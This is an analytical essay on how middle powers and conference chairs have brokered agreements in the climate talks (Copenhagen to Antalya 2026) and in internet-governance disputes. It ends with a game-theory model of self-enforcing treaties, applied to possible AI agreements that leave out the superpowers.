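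Espinosa released her text on the afternoon of the last day, 10 December, when delegates had little time to reopen it. By then they knew roughly what it would contain, and many stood and applauded. Bolivia objected that the emission cuts were far too weak. Early the next morning, Espinosa ruled that consensus did not mean unanimity or give one country a veto, and declared the decisions adopted. Bolivia said it would go to the International Court of Justice, but the decisions stood. They brought most of the Copenhagen Accord into the UN process and created the Green Climate Fund.

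Bolivia had a fair legal complaint, since many people take consensus to mean that nobody formally objects, but Espinosa's ruling held because almost every other government supported her. Other presidents have tried something similar with less goodwill. At Doha in 2012, the Qatari president gavelled through a decision over the protests of Russia, Belarus and Ukraine. The three countries retaliated the following June by blocking the agenda of one of the convention's permanent committees for the whole session. At Baku in 2024, the president gavelled through a finance goal of 300 billion dollars a year while India was asking for the floor, according to *COP31*, a column in the Turkish newspaper Ekonomim. The Indian negotiator then called the figure an optical illusion.

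Kai Monheim's 2014 book, *How Effective Negotiation Management Promotes Multilateral Cooperation*, extends the comparison of Copenhagen and Cancún he made in *The 'power of process'*. It adds two more cases of failure followed by success. Trade ministers failed to launch a new round of talks at Seattle in 1999 but succeeded at Doha in 2001. Negotiations on trade in genetically modified organisms collapsed at Cartagena in 1999 but succeeded at Montreal in 2000. Monheim argues that the successful talks in each pair were better managed. They were more open, the organisers were more capable and the person in charge had more authority. Delegates also spent more time reasoning with one another and less time trading demands.

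Comparing these pairs is useful because the parties and subjects stay roughly constant, but in each pair the success came after the failure. Governments that have just had an embarrassing failure may lower their demands and try harder to avoid another, whoever chairs the talks. Mexico also had an easier task than Denmark, because nobody expected a full treaty at Cancún and much of the substance already existed. Monheim shows that good management accompanied agreement in all three pairs, but his design cannot fully separate its effect from that of the earlier failure.

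### Paris, 2015, and the deal made in Beijing

France spent a year preparing for the Paris conference. Laurent Fabius, the foreign minister, met other ministers repeatedly during 2015, while his chief negotiator, Laurence Tubiana, and French embassies gathered governments' positions. Leaders had arrived at the end of the Copenhagen conference and taken over the negotiations, so Fabius invited them to Paris for the first day. They gave their speeches on 30 November and publicly told their negotiators to reach an agreement.

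For the first week, co-chairs from Algeria and the United States managed the draft, as they had all year. They handed it over on 5 December, still full of brackets, and Fabius took control. He put ministers, often in pairs, in charge of the hardest issues. For example, James Fletcher of Saint Lucia and Tine Sundtoft of Norway handled the long-term goals and the system for raising targets over time. Fabius published new drafts on 9 and 10 December, each with fewer brackets, and a complete text with none on 12 December.

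American lawyers then noticed that the text said developed countries "shall" lead by setting economy-wide targets to cut emissions, where earlier drafts had said "should". This new legal duty could have forced Obama to ask the Senate for approval, which he wouldn't get. John Kerry, the secretary of state, told Fabius that the United States could not accept it. Reopening the article would have invited other countries to reopen theirs, so French and American officials spoke to the main groups privately. A secretariat official then read out the change back to "should" in a list of minor corrections. Fabius said he saw no objection and brought down the gavel. Nicaragua had wanted to object to the agreement, but Fabius let its delegate speak only afterwards.

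Fabius could present a substantive legal change as a correction because other governments trusted him and wanted the agreement. If Rasmussen had tried this in 2009, delegations would probably have seen it as another Danish text.

But France may deserve less credit than this account gives it. On 12 November 2014, Obama and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, announced their countries' climate targets together in Beijing. The United States would cut emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025, and China would try to stop its emissions rising by about 2030. Officials from the two countries had worked on the announcement in secret for months, without a third party. For twenty years the main dispute had been whether China should have obligations similar to those of rich countries. The two governments addressed this by saying that responsibilities would differ "in light of different national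 circumstances", and those words went into the Paris Agreement.

Governments had also stopped negotiating one another's targets. At Warsaw in 2013 they agreed that each country would propose its own, and more than 180 had done so before the Paris conference opened. The Paris Agreement requires every party to submit a target and report on its progress, but not to meet the target. This removed the dispute over targets that had dominated the Kyoto talks. On this view, any competent host could have secured agreement at Paris, much as Moravcsik would expect.

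However, a deal between the strongest states was not enough at Copenhagen. The United States, China and India had agreed on the accord, which also used self-set pledges, but the conference refused to adopt it. The Cancún conference then adopted most of the same substance without any new bargain between the United States and China. The Beijing announcement and the self-set targets probably explain why an agreement like Paris was possible, while French management better explains why nearly 200 governments adopted it on time. Paris had both advantages, so we can't know how it would have gone with only one.

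### The secretariat and the scientists

A conference president has help from the climate secretariat in Bonn, which arranges meetings, compiles countries' reports and prepares documents. But the convention gives the secretariat no authority to propose targets or judge whether a country is doing enough. In a 2009 study, the political scientist Per-Olof Busch wrote that the secretariat was "making a living in a straitjacket", because governments' interests differed so much that they would have punished any sign of independence.

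*A Special Relationship*, a 2007 article by Depledge, describes a way around these limits. Secretariat staff know the rules, the history of each paragraph and what delegations have said before. They can draft a compromise and give it to the chair to present under his or her own name, which gives the staff influence without their seeming to lead. The arrangement depends on the chair's willingness to listen, but at Copenhagen, Rasmussen's team relied heavily on its own advisers.

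The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has helped negotiators without mediating between them. Since 1988 it has organised scientists to assess existing research, and government delegates then approve the summary of each report line by line. This makes the summaries cautious and slow to produce, but it means Saudi Arabia, China and the United States have accepted the main findings before they negotiate. In 1995, two years before Kyoto, the panel found a discernible human influence on the climate. Its reports of 2013 and 2014 showed that warming depends roughly on the total carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, so emissions have to reach about net zero for warming to stop. The Paris Agreement's long-term goal reflects that finding.

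Parties that agree on the facts may still argue about who should pay, and opponents can also attack the science or delay the reports that present it. In 2018 the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a COP "welcome" an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming. Carbon Brief's *Bonn climate talks* (2026) reports that many countries at preparatory talks in June 2026 complained of "coordinated attacks" on science by fossil-fuel interests. Prothom Alo's *COP31 fails to agree climate deal in chaotic finale* reports that Saudi Arabia, India and Kenya later tried to delay the IPCC's next major reports. Bianet's *The physics of a stalemate*, a Turkish opinion article, says this resistance weakened support for having the reports ready in time for the 2028 review of global progress.

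### Belém, 2025

Brazil presided over the climate talks at Belém in 2025, the first year without an American delegation since governments adopted the climate convention, according to C2ES, an American climate policy institute. The talks nearly stalled before they began because countries wanted to add eight items to a full agenda, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025). The conference president, André Corrêa do Lago, moved the most disputed items into his own consultations so that the rest of the work could start. IISD's *Challenging COP 30 Talks Elude Consensus on Fossil Fuels, Deforestation* describes a harsher mood than in earlier years, with countries blaming each other more and raising more procedural objections.

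About 80 countries wanted a roadmap for moving away from oil, gas and coal. China, Russia and Saudi Arabia would not accept any new obligation to do so, according to *COP30 wrap* (Hurley, Ainger and colleagues, 2025). Corrêa do Lago released a draft that did not mention the roadmap, which angered many delegates, and the conference ran into an extra day. The text from the all-night talks, the "global mutirão" (a Brazilian term for collective effort), called for tripling the money for adaptation to climate change by 2035 but did not name fossil fuels.

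In the closing session, Corrêa do Lago offered the disappointed countries two roadmaps outside the text, one on fossil fuels and one on deforestation. C2ES reports that he promised to support work on them "under the Presidency's responsibility". This didn't need other governments' approval, so none of them could block it. The roadmaps had no legal standing with the parties, but they gave the 80 countries a reason to let the decision through. Chairs rarely have anything of their own to offer in a negotiation, but here a middle power found something that required no concession from the objectors.

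### Antalya, 2026

The next conference had two countries in charge because neither would give way. Türkiye and Australia had both applied in 2022 to host it, and their regional group had to choose by consensus. At Belém they agreed that Türkiye would host in Antalya and hold the presidency, while Australia's climate minister, Chris Bowen, would be "president of negotiations". Dialogue Earth's *How Türkiye and Australia could lead climate diplomacy at COP31* notes that Germany lent Fiji a venue in 2017 and Spain lent Chile one in 2019, but those arrangements were needed because of logistical limits in Fiji and political unrest in Chile.

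The arrangement had some merit, because a host wants publicity and a legacy, while a mediator needs delegations to believe that it isn't using the talks for its own ends. Ekonomim's columnist thought two countries might do these jobs better than one. But the written agreement gave Australia "exclusive" powers over the negotiations without fully defining them. If the partners disagreed, they were to consult until both were satisfied, according to UNN's *Official*, which cites Politico. This left them no quick way to settle a dispute on the last night.

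Australia and Türkiye disagreed publicly before COP31 opened about who would have the final say. The Straits Times' *Turkey, Australia’s joint COP31 leadership raises doubts* reports that, asked in June who would bring down the final gavel, Australia's Bowen said he and Murat Kurum, Türkiye's environment minister, would do it together. In September Kurum said that Türkiye was not co-chairing with Australia and that the final decision rested with the presidency.

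Bowen wanted a "cover decision", an optional overall political statement that the hosts called the Antalya Pact. The draft left out fossil fuels and instead promoted electrification and carbon capture. allAfrica reports that this seemed acceptable to Saudi Arabia but angered the EU and several island states. About 130 countries backed a letter asking the hosts to include the 2023 Dubai promise to transition away from fossil fuels.

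In the last days, delegations complained about access to the two presidents. Negotiators from several regions told Reuters that Saudi officials met the presidents regularly, while a small island state's meeting was cancelled more than once (*Saudi Arabia's influence loomed large over failed COP31 deal*, 2026). The Turkish presidency denied giving anyone preferential treatment. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) reports almost the opposite complaint, that several developing-country groups had no consultation after 19 November and suspected the hosts were talking only to rich countries. It says some groups then took their case to the Australians and afterwards to the Turks, and one frustrated negotiator suggested that Türkiye take over the negotiations. The article relies on unnamed sources and was written for an advocacy group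 that often supports developing countries' positions.

The accounts differ on who was favoured, but they all describe delegations that did not know what the chair was telling others. Mexico had avoided this in 2010 by reporting back to everyone. HeadTopics' *COP31 talks in Antalya collapse as Bowen fails to secure Antalya Pact* adds that some delegates did not know who had the final say, and that translation slowed the last hours. HeadTopics is a news aggregator and weak evidence by itself, but Bowen's and Kurum's statements make the confusion plausible.

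New texts, which still did not name fossil fuels, appeared early on Sunday 22 November, two days after the scheduled close. Kurum chaired the closing session that afternoon. Ireland's climate minister, Darragh O'Brien, rejected the pact on behalf of the EU almost as soon as Kurum began to introduce it. When Ghana's minister then spoke for the African Group, Kurum cut her off after about a minute so that he could finish his introduction. Simon Stiell, the head of the climate secretariat, walked over to advise Kurum, and a live microphone caught Kurum telling him to take his seat. The group's chair protested that Kurum had shown no respect to 54 countries. The COP Observatory's *Who gets to explain a failure?* (2026), an eyewitness account by the political scientist Jen Iris Allan, notes that the African Group could support the texts despite objecting to parts of them, particularly the vague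 promise on adaptation money.

Kurum declared that there was no consensus. Winters and Bittle (2026), in *How COP31 became climate diplomacy's 'darkest moment'*, write that more than 90 countries objected. Allan lists far fewer that objected on the floor: the EU, Panama, Vanuatu, Belize, the Marshall Islands, Norway and a few others. Even if the EU's 27 members are counted separately, she names only 32 countries. On either count, too many countries objected for Kurum to overrule them as Espinosa overruled Bolivia.

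Governments still agreed on 36 agenda items by the presidency's count, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. They extended a programme to help workers and communities through the shift to clean energy by three years, approved guidance on carbon markets and gave the Adaptation Fund a new board. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) calls several of the outcomes fairly limited or procedural. About 80 countries also signed a voluntary pledge that electricity would supply 35% of the world's final energy use by 2035. But governments reached no deal on the programme for cutting emissions or on guidance for national targets. They also put off deciding how they should make decisions, so the consensus rule stayed in place.

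It is hard to say how much the divided leadership contributed. Presidency sources told Hürriyet that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, and that the EU had then raised objections about trade. If that is true, a deal was close, and a clearer chain of command might have secured it. But the sources had an interest in blaming someone else, and delegates told Reuters that the Saudis never moved. If the Saudis and the EU were both as inflexible as they seemed, a single president could not have found a text they would both accept. The hosts could still have limited the damage by issuing a declaration in their own name, which a developing-country negotiator suggested, according to Chatterjee and Kung. This would have resembled Corrêa do Lago's solution at Belém.

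### What changed when the United States left

The United States also sent no official delegation to Antalya and was withdrawing from the convention, as Fakti.bg's *Key Players at the COP31 Climate Summit* had predicted. Several negotiators told Reuters that its absence and the loss of close US-Chinese coordination had strengthened Saudi Arabia. American and Chinese officials had often worked out what each could accept before a COP, and the COP president could then draft within those limits. They did so weeks before the 2023 Dubai conference, with a joint statement on replacing coal, oil and gas. Singapore's environment minister, Grace Fu, said at Antalya that the boundaries of the discussion had become less clear without one or two major players to define them.

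China did not take over the American role. Hurley and colleagues found that at Belém it was more interested in its own trade concerns than in leading the talks. The EU was ambitious but could not persuade Saudi Arabia to change its position, and Türkiye and Australia had little to offer either side.

The absence of the United States cannot fully explain the failure in Antalya, because the Belém conference reached agreement without it. But Brazil got that agreement by leaving out the subject on which American pressure had mattered most. In Antalya a year later, the EU and its allies refused to leave it out again, and the hosts had no powerful government to help them persuade the Saudis.

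Some governments have stopped waiting for consensus. In April 2026, 57 countries met in Santa Marta, Colombia, for the first conference on transitioning away from fossil fuels. Tuvalu and Ireland plan to co-host another in 2027. Saudi Arabia cannot block a text at these meetings, but it has no obligation to follow decisions made there.

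## Who mediated the disputes over control of the internet?

Only governments could accept or reject the text at the climate conferences, but they have never had that much control over the internet, because companies, universities and non-profit bodies built most of it and still run it. Middle powers have mediated several disputes over who should control it, and the results range from a discussion forum to a telecommunications treaty that the United States refused to sign.

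### The root, the contract and the rival claims

Computers find one another by number, but people use names such as example.org. To turn that name into a number, a computer can query a root server to find which machines keep the records for .org, and those machines direct it to the records for example.org. The root servers all hold copies of one small file, the root zone, which lists every top-level domain, such as .org, .br for Brazil and .cn for China. Whoever controls that file could in principle make a country's domain stop working for most of the world.

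In 1998 the Clinton administration put a new non-profit corporation in California, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), in charge of managing internet names and addresses. The legal review site Jotwell lists three agreements that tied ICANN to the US Department of Commerce. Other governments cared most about the contract to perform the "IANA functions", which include keeping the central registers of domain names and addresses. Under this contract, ICANN couldn't change the root zone file by itself. If Brazil wanted to move .br to new servers, ICANN checked the request, the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, authorised it, and the American company VeriSign edited the file.

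Washington never openly used this power to cut off a country, but other governments disliked relying on its restraint. China wanted to give the job to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. Brazil, India and many other developing countries also wanted governments to oversee the system together. The United States and most internet companies wanted to leave the job to the private sector. The engineers who ran the system thought diplomats knew too little about it to be useful.

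The engineers made decisions by rough consensus and ignored extreme views, while at the UN one dissenter could hold up all the other diplomats. Nitin Desai, an Indian former UN official who had organised several world summits, called the engineers' rule an "everybody but the nut cases" consensus and envied them for it.

### A Swiss mediator and a working group, 2003–05

The dispute reached a critical point at the World Summit on the Information Society, which the UN held in two phases, in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. *The Working Group on Internet Governance* (Drake, 2016) contains participants' recollections. They are unusually detailed about what happened in closed meetings, but many of the contributors were describing their own work, and ICANN helped pay for the book.

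By the autumn of 2003 the draft for Geneva contained five incompatible proposals on the internet. Fiona Alexander, one of the American negotiators, recalls that the chair kept announcing meetings of a drafting group that was not meeting. Her British counterpart suggested that they approach the Swiss envoy, Markus Kummer, who agreed to convene the group. The United States, the strongest state, therefore helped find the broker. In November the preparatory committee formally asked Switzerland to mediate on the unresolved issues.

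Kummer saw that governments would not agree on which organisation should be in charge, so he proposed that a working group study the question before Tunis. Delegates then argued over who would control the group. Some wanted a purely intergovernmental body, while others wanted the private sector to lead. They settled on asking the UN secretary-general to set it up. This put the group within the UN, as the first camp wanted, but freed it from the summit's rules, which let governments exclude everyone else. Those rules had just required Kummer to send ICANN's president, Paul Twomey, out of the room.

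The UN hired Kummer to run the group's secretariat and chose Desai as its chair. Kummer spent months consulting on the membership so that the list would surprise nobody. Brazil, for example, wanted a balance between supporters and opponents of ICANN. Half of the 40 members came from governments and half from companies, civil society and the technical bodies. The United States stayed out so that it would not have to agree to the group's report, according to Intellectual Property Watch. Kummer raised only about half of the two million dollars he had planned for, partly from ICANN, and could not afford researchers. The members had to write the papers themselves, which he thought made the result more credible.

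Desai's members could not agree on who should oversee ICANN, so he decided against a single compromise text and the group published four models in July 2005. One would have replaced the US government with a new Global Internet Council as ICANN's overseer, while another would have created no oversight body. The members did agree that no single government should have a pre-eminent role, as Pinsent Masons' *Internet governance* reports. Desai argued that if the group had offered one model, governments that disliked it might have rejected the rest of the report, including its proposal for a permanent discussion forum.

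In September 2005 the European Union, with Britain speaking for it, moved away from the American position and proposed a "new cooperation model" that would give governments a larger role. The US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, complained to London. Two days before the Tunis summit, the talks were still deadlocked. David Hendon, the British official negotiating for the EU, decided that the only hope was language that "no country currently owned" and that each could interpret in its own way, so he came up with the phrase "enhanced cooperation".

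One of Hendon's colleagues wrote half a page around the phrase and showed it to the Americans. Raúl Echeberría, a Uruguayan who ran Latin America's internet address registry, took it to the Brazilians, who were speaking informally for the countries that wanted intergovernmental control. Both delegations said they might accept it. A drafting group under a Swiss official then added so many clauses that the chair of the negotiations, Masood Khan of Pakistan, compared the text to a Christmas tree. Khan wrote his own version, and the committee agreed on it late the night before the summit opened. WSIS's *Report of the Resumed Session of the Third Meeting* (2006) records that he thanked seven delegates by name for their help, from Canada, Egypt, Ghana, Mexico, Singapore, Switzerland and Uruguay.

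The agreement, the Tunis Agenda, recognised that all governments should have an equal role in international internet governance and called for enhanced cooperation without saying what that would involve. It also created the Internet Governance Forum, where governments, companies, engineers and activists meet as equals. Under the agenda, the forum has "no oversight function" and cannot bind anyone. The United States had conceded the principle of an equal role for governments and accepted a forum for discussing it, but kept its contract. Ten years later, Juan Fernández González, a Cuban member of the working group, wrote that the issues and positions on oversight were still exactly the same.

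The brokers saved the summit by postponing the question of internet control in 2003 and using vague wording about it in 2005. They made more progress on who could take part. At Tunis, unlike at Geneva, the chair regularly invited outside experts to speak during the negotiations, though the experts could not request to speak.

### Dubai, 2012

In December 2012, governments met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 ITU treaty. Some wanted to extend it to the internet. The conference chair, Mohamed Al Ghanim, headed the telecommunications regulator of the United Arab Emirates, the host country. During the conference, the Emirates joined Russia, China, Saudi Arabia and others in proposing government control over internet names and numbers. The group withdrew the proposal, but by then the host looked like a party to the dispute.

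The head of the ITU had promised to decide by consensus. At about half past one in the morning on 13 December, Al Ghanim asked for a "sense of the room" on a resolution about the ITU's role in the internet. Delegates raised their name plates, and he declared that the majority had adopted it. *WCIT Split After Split “Vote” On Internet Governance Resolution* (Ermert, 2012) reports that New Zealand, Sweden and Spain entered reservations. The resolution was not part of the treaty, but it confirmed the fears of governments that had come to Dubai to keep the ITU from gaining control of the internet.

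The final break came that evening over a sentence in the preamble recognising states' right of access to international telecommunication services. Its supporters included countries under American sanctions. Opponents said human rights belong to individuals rather than states, according to ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai*. Iran called for a vote, and the sentence passed by 77 to 33.

The next day 89 of the 144 delegations entitled to sign did so. The 55 that didn't included the United States, Japan, most of Europe, Kenya and Costa Rica. In 1988, 112 countries had signed the earlier treaty on the spot. The majority couldn't impose the new rules on the rest because, as the ITU explained afterwards, the 1988 treaty still governs relations between a country that joined the new one and a country that didn't. Brazil signed, for instance, but its new commitments don't apply to its dealings with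 the United States.

Al Ghanim's handling made the split worse, but a better chair might not have prevented it. The American ambassador, Terry Kramer, said his delegation had not come to discuss the internet, and Ermert found that the Americans and Europeans would refuse a text with even slight implications for it. The other side had already given up a lot. The final treaty stated that it did not cover the content of communications, and its article on spam did not use the word "spam". The United States conceded almost nothing and had little to lose by leaving, since the companies and networks that made the internet valuable were largely in countries that refused to sign.

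### Did Brazil make Washington give up its contract?

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, began to leak documents about its surveillance. Some showed that it had spied on Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, who called off a state visit to Washington. A few months after the first leaks, ICANN and the other main technical bodies issued the Montevideo Statement, which said that the surveillance had damaged users' trust and called for faster progress in making the IANA functions international. ICANN's chief executive, Fadi Chehadé, then met Rousseff, and they agreed to hold a world meeting in Brazil.

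On 14 March 2014 the NTIA announced that it intended to give up its role. The NETmundial meeting opened in São Paulo nearly six weeks later, so the meeting itself didn't cause the decision, but the prospect of it might have.

The Hindu's *Quietly, symbolically, U.S. control of the Internet through ICANN just ended* argues that outside pressure led the US to give up control of ICANN. It says that ICANN and the US government would probably have carried on as before for another decade if Snowden had not provoked the engineers, and it describes the pact with Rousseff as a stroke of political brilliance. The timing is consistent with this account, because a government that expected a hostile meeting in April had a good reason to act in March. According to an article on the site of the Brazilian registry NIC.br, Chehadé said that White House staff had been involved in both the timing and the content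 of the announcement.

But the United States had planned to give up its role since 1998. Kehl (2015) told Congress that the transition was the "logical culmination" of a privatisation that began that year, when officials said they would recognise a private corporation to run the system. In 2009 Washington ended a separate agreement that had given it more direct control over ICANN (eWeek, *U.S. Giving Up Internet Control?*). The Indian Centre for Internet & Society cites Snowden's disclosures as one reason for the timing but puts ICANN's maturity first, noting that most governments had stopped complaining about its legitimacy and were sending representatives to its meetings.

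The old plan explains why the Americans were willing to give up the contract, but not why they acted in 2014 after leaving it in place for sixteen years. Snowden's leaks and the revolt of the technical bodies explain the timing better, and Brazil channelled the revolt into a scheduled conference. Brazil probably brought the American announcement forward, perhaps by a year or more, though only White House records could confirm this.

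Brazil's clearer contribution came after the announcement. NETmundial (2014) reports that 1,229 people from 97 countries took part on the meeting's first day. Officials queued at one microphone while companies, activists and engineers used others, and the chair called on each in turn. The meeting produced an eight-page, non-binding statement that endorsed the American plan. Brazil had spoken for Washington's opponents in 2005, so its support made it harder to dismiss the transition as an American trick. Brazil got very little on surveillance in return. In the statement, participants said that mass surveillance undermined trust in the internet and asked for more dialogue about it.

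The NTIA also said it would not accept a plan that gave its role to another government or to an intergovernmental organisation, and neither NETmundial nor Brazil changed that condition. The leaders of the technical bodies welcomed the announcement, as Internet Society's *Internet Technical Leaders Welcome #IANA Globalization Progress* (2014) records. ICANN's community then spent two years designing committees and bylaws to hold ICANN to account. Four American states sued to stop the transfer, but a federal court in Texas turned them down, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016, as Intellectual Property Watch's *Last Formal Tie To Historic US Internet Control Is Cut* (2016) reported.

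The largest concession in these disputes was the United States giving up its control over ICANN. *When public principals give up control over private agents* (2019) treats this as a puzzle, because the United States lost both a source of power and a way to hold ICANN to account. But control passed to a private corporation that is still in California and subject to American law, and no other government gained a veto. The Internet Governance Project's review, *ICANN's Accountability and Transparency* (2022), judged that ICANN had kept to its new obligations, and noted that some governments would still prefer a treaty organisation.

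### Singapore and the cyber working group, 2021–25

Governments have also argued at the UN about what they may do to one another's computers. In 2015 a group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms, such as not damaging another state's critical infrastructure in peacetime. Russia then wanted a treaty. The United States and its allies thought existing international law was enough and suspected a treaty would be used to justify censorship. In 2018 the General Assembly approved both sides' plans, so the UN ran two groups on the same subject, an American-backed one under a Brazilian chair and a Russian-backed one under a Swiss chair. Both groups reached agreement in 2021.

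A single working group, open to every UN member, then took over, with Singapore's ambassador, Burhan Gafoor, as chair. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine a few months after the group began work. The group could decide only by consensus, so any government could have ended it. Gafoor kept it going by seeking agreement in small steps. He drafted a progress report each year, and once governments had adopted it, he treated its contents as settled and built the next draft on them. This was how governments agreed on a directory of officials they could contact in one another's countries in a cyber emergency, which opened in 2024.

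In the last report, in July 2025, governments had to settle what would replace the group. France and Egypt had led a proposal for a permanent programme to put the existing norms into practice, which the United States supported, while Russia wanted a permanent body that could work towards a treaty. Gafoor's final text set up one Global Mechanism with annual meetings, two specialised groups and a review every five years. Governments will use it to discuss how international law applies, and they may raise the idea of new binding obligations but have no duty to negotiate any. Western governments gave up the specialised group on international law they had wanted, and Russia accepted a body without a mandate to write a treaty. The group adopted the report by consensus on 11 July, and governments planned the mechanism's first organisational meeting for March 2026.

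Gafoor's mediation is one of the better examples of brokering by a small state, since the United States, Russia and China all had to agree and relations between them were very poor. But they gave up little. The norms are still voluntary, the new mechanism works by consensus like the old one, and neither the United States nor Russia had to stop any cyber operation. Both had reason to prefer one permanent forum to another round of rival groups, so Gafoor may have found a compromise they were already prepared to accept.

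### An Algerian chair and a cybercrime treaty

The UN cybercrime convention is the only new, generally accepted treaty to come out of these disputes. Russia proposed negotiating it, and the General Assembly approved the proposal in December 2019 by 79 votes to 60. The United States and European countries opposed the proposal because they already had a treaty, the Budapest Convention of 2001, which Russia had refused to join.

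The draft rules for the talks would have let a simple majority settle disputed points. Before the talks began, Brazil proposed requiring a two-thirds majority instead, with votes allowed only after the chair had declared that efforts to reach consensus were exhausted. The Assembly adopted the amendment in May 2021 by 88 votes to 42. Neither Russia's supporters nor the Western group could now expect to push a text through alone, so both had a reason to bargain.

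Faouzia Boumaiza Mebarki, an Algerian diplomat, chaired the committee. Russia wanted the treaty to cover a long list of crimes, including several that depended on what people said online, while Western governments wanted a short list and strong human-rights safeguards. When the February 2024 session, meant to be the last, ended without agreement, Mebarki got more time, consulted governments, and wrote a revised text. It listed eleven offences, such as hacking, online fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse material, and included an article forbidding governments to use the treaty to suppress human rights. In August, Iran called for votes to delete this article and other safeguards. It lost the vote on the human-rights article by 102 to 23, and the committee then adopted the full text by consensus. The General Assembly adopted the treaty on 24 December 2024.

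Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and a large group of technology companies opposed the resulting treaty. Their main objection is that it covers far more than its eleven offences. Governments must help one another collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years, even if no computer was used to commit it. In some countries that could include criticising the ruler or having a same-sex relationship. A government may refuse a request if it suspects persecution, but it doesn't have to. The critics also say the treaty gives too little protection to researchers who break into systems to report their flaws.

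By the host's count, 72 states, including Russia, China, Britain and France, signed the treaty when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. States can sign until the end of 2026, and the treaty needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Mebarki's compromise brought the United States from opposing any treaty to joining the consensus on this one's text, which was more than Al Ghanim achieved in Dubai. But the United States did not sign in Hanoi, and the compromise left it with no obligations.

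### The review of December 2025

The dispute from Tunis resumed in 2025, when the General Assembly reviewed twenty years of the information-society process. It asked the ambassadors of Kenya and Albania to lead the talks. The two ambassadors published successive drafts, took comments from companies and civil society as well as governments, and reached a consensus outcome on 17 December.

Its main decision was to make the Internet Governance Forum permanent, so the Assembly no longer had to renew the forum's mandate every few years. Governments left the forum's powers unchanged, and ICANN continued to manage the root of the domain name system. Twenty years earlier, some delegates had thought the forum unnecessary and others had wanted a body with real authority. By 2025 almost everyone found the forum useful, and it had no power to act against their interests.

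### Agreements that need the operators' consent

In the nuclear talks, governments made promises about enriched uranium from plants they owned or closely controlled. Climate treaties leave governments to regulate their own companies. Twelve independent organisations run the internet's root servers, including American bodies, a Swedish company, a Dutch-based association and a Japanese research group. If the UN had voted to move the root zone to Geneva, these operators could have kept copying the root zone file from California, and most networks would have followed them.

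A broker on this subject therefore had to persuade people who had no vote at the UN. Kummer flew to an ICANN meeting in Kuala Lumpur in 2004 to assure the engineers that the UN was not trying to take over, and Desai put some of them on the working group. Chehadé and the other technical leaders probably did as much as Rousseff to change the American position in 2014, since Washington had always justified its role as protecting their work. However, the broker could not always keep the operators in the talks. During Singapore's chairmanship, Russia used its right of objection to keep Microsoft and many other organisations out of the formal meetings, and Gafoor had to consult them separately.

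This helps to explain why most of the results were forums, norms or changes to a contract. Engineers can adopt a norm without waiting for parliaments, and ICANN could rewrite its own bylaws, but no private body can ratify a treaty. The cybercrime convention is the exception because it deals mainly with the work of police and courts, which governments control.

Like the internet's operators, AI developers are private and mostly based in the superpowers, and some have signed voluntary commitments alongside governments. But internet operators all lose if the network splits, so they had a strong common interest in a settlement that kept a single root for the domain name system. AI developers are competitors, and a rule that slows one of them down may help another. A middle power that wanted their consent would have to offer something other than preserving a shared system.

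## Can an agreement made without the superpowers bind or move them?

An AI treaty among middle powers would not bind the United States or China, so it could restrain them only by changing what they stood to gain or lose. Environmental treaties also depend on incentives, because no authority above governments can make them keep their promises. A treaty survives only if each member does better by staying than by leaving. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) concluded that such treaties can do little when many countries share a problem.

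### Why the treaty stops at four members

Suppose ten identical states could each restrain some dangerous activity. A state that does so gives up 3.5 units of benefit and provides 1 unit to each of the ten, including itself. If it acts alone, it therefore loses 2.5 units overall. If all ten act, each receives 10 units and gives up 3.5, for a net gain of 6.5. But each would prefer that only the other nine act, because it would then receive 9 units and give up nothing.

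Suppose some of them sign a treaty and restrain themselves only when doing so leaves the members better off. Three members would each get 3 but lose 3.5, so they would stop. Four members would each get 4, a net gain of 0.5. None of the four would leave, because the remaining three would then stop and the one that left would get nothing. A fifth member would leave, because it would gain a net 1.5 inside the treaty but 4 outside it, where it would still benefit from the other four's restraint. The treaty therefore settles at four members, who gain 0.5 each, while the six outsiders gain 4 each.

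Adding more states doesn't help. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) uses the same kind of model with different numbers. In that model, a self-enforcing treaty has three members however many countries there are.

A penalty on outsiders can change this. A state that leaves a group of five or more saves 3.5 and loses 1, for a net gain of 2.5. If every outsider faces a penalty of at least 2.5, no state gains by leaving, and all ten stay. The members then never have to impose the penalty, provided everyone believes they would.

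Members usually have to create the penalty for staying out themselves, for example by cutting trade. Suppose an outsider loses 0.5 for each member that cuts trade with it. Four members can inflict a loss of 2, which isn't enough to bring in a fifth state. Five can inflict 2.5, and each new member after that adds to the loss. If outsiders retaliate, so that both sides lose 0.5 for each broken trade link, early members lose their trade with everyone still outside. A state then breaks even by joining only when seven others are already in.

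Barrett and Dannenberg expect retaliation, because a promise not to retaliate isn't credible. They also tested linking trade to cooperation in a laboratory game. When a single player could trigger the link, groups tried it more often but were less likely to get everyone to cooperate. Groups did better overall when the link took effect only after enough players had voted for it. This supports an entry-into-force clause that delays sanctions until the coalition is large enough for them to work.

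### When two outsiders cause most of the danger

The states in this example are identical, which doesn't fit AI well. Suppose instead that two large states cause four-fifths of the danger. Restraint by either is worth 4 to every state, while restraint by any of the eight smaller ones is worth only 0.25. Universal restraint is still worth 10 to each. The large states have more to lose, so each gives up 7 by restraining itself.

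If the eight smaller states restrain themselves and each still gives up 3.5 to do so, each gets back 8 × 0.25 = 2, a net loss of 1.5. They would be better off without a treaty. If none of them has frontier developers, each might give up much less, perhaps 0.5, and would then gain 1.5 overall. But four-fifths of the danger would remain, and neither large state would have a new reason to restrain itself, because doing so would still leave it 3 worse off whatever the eight did.

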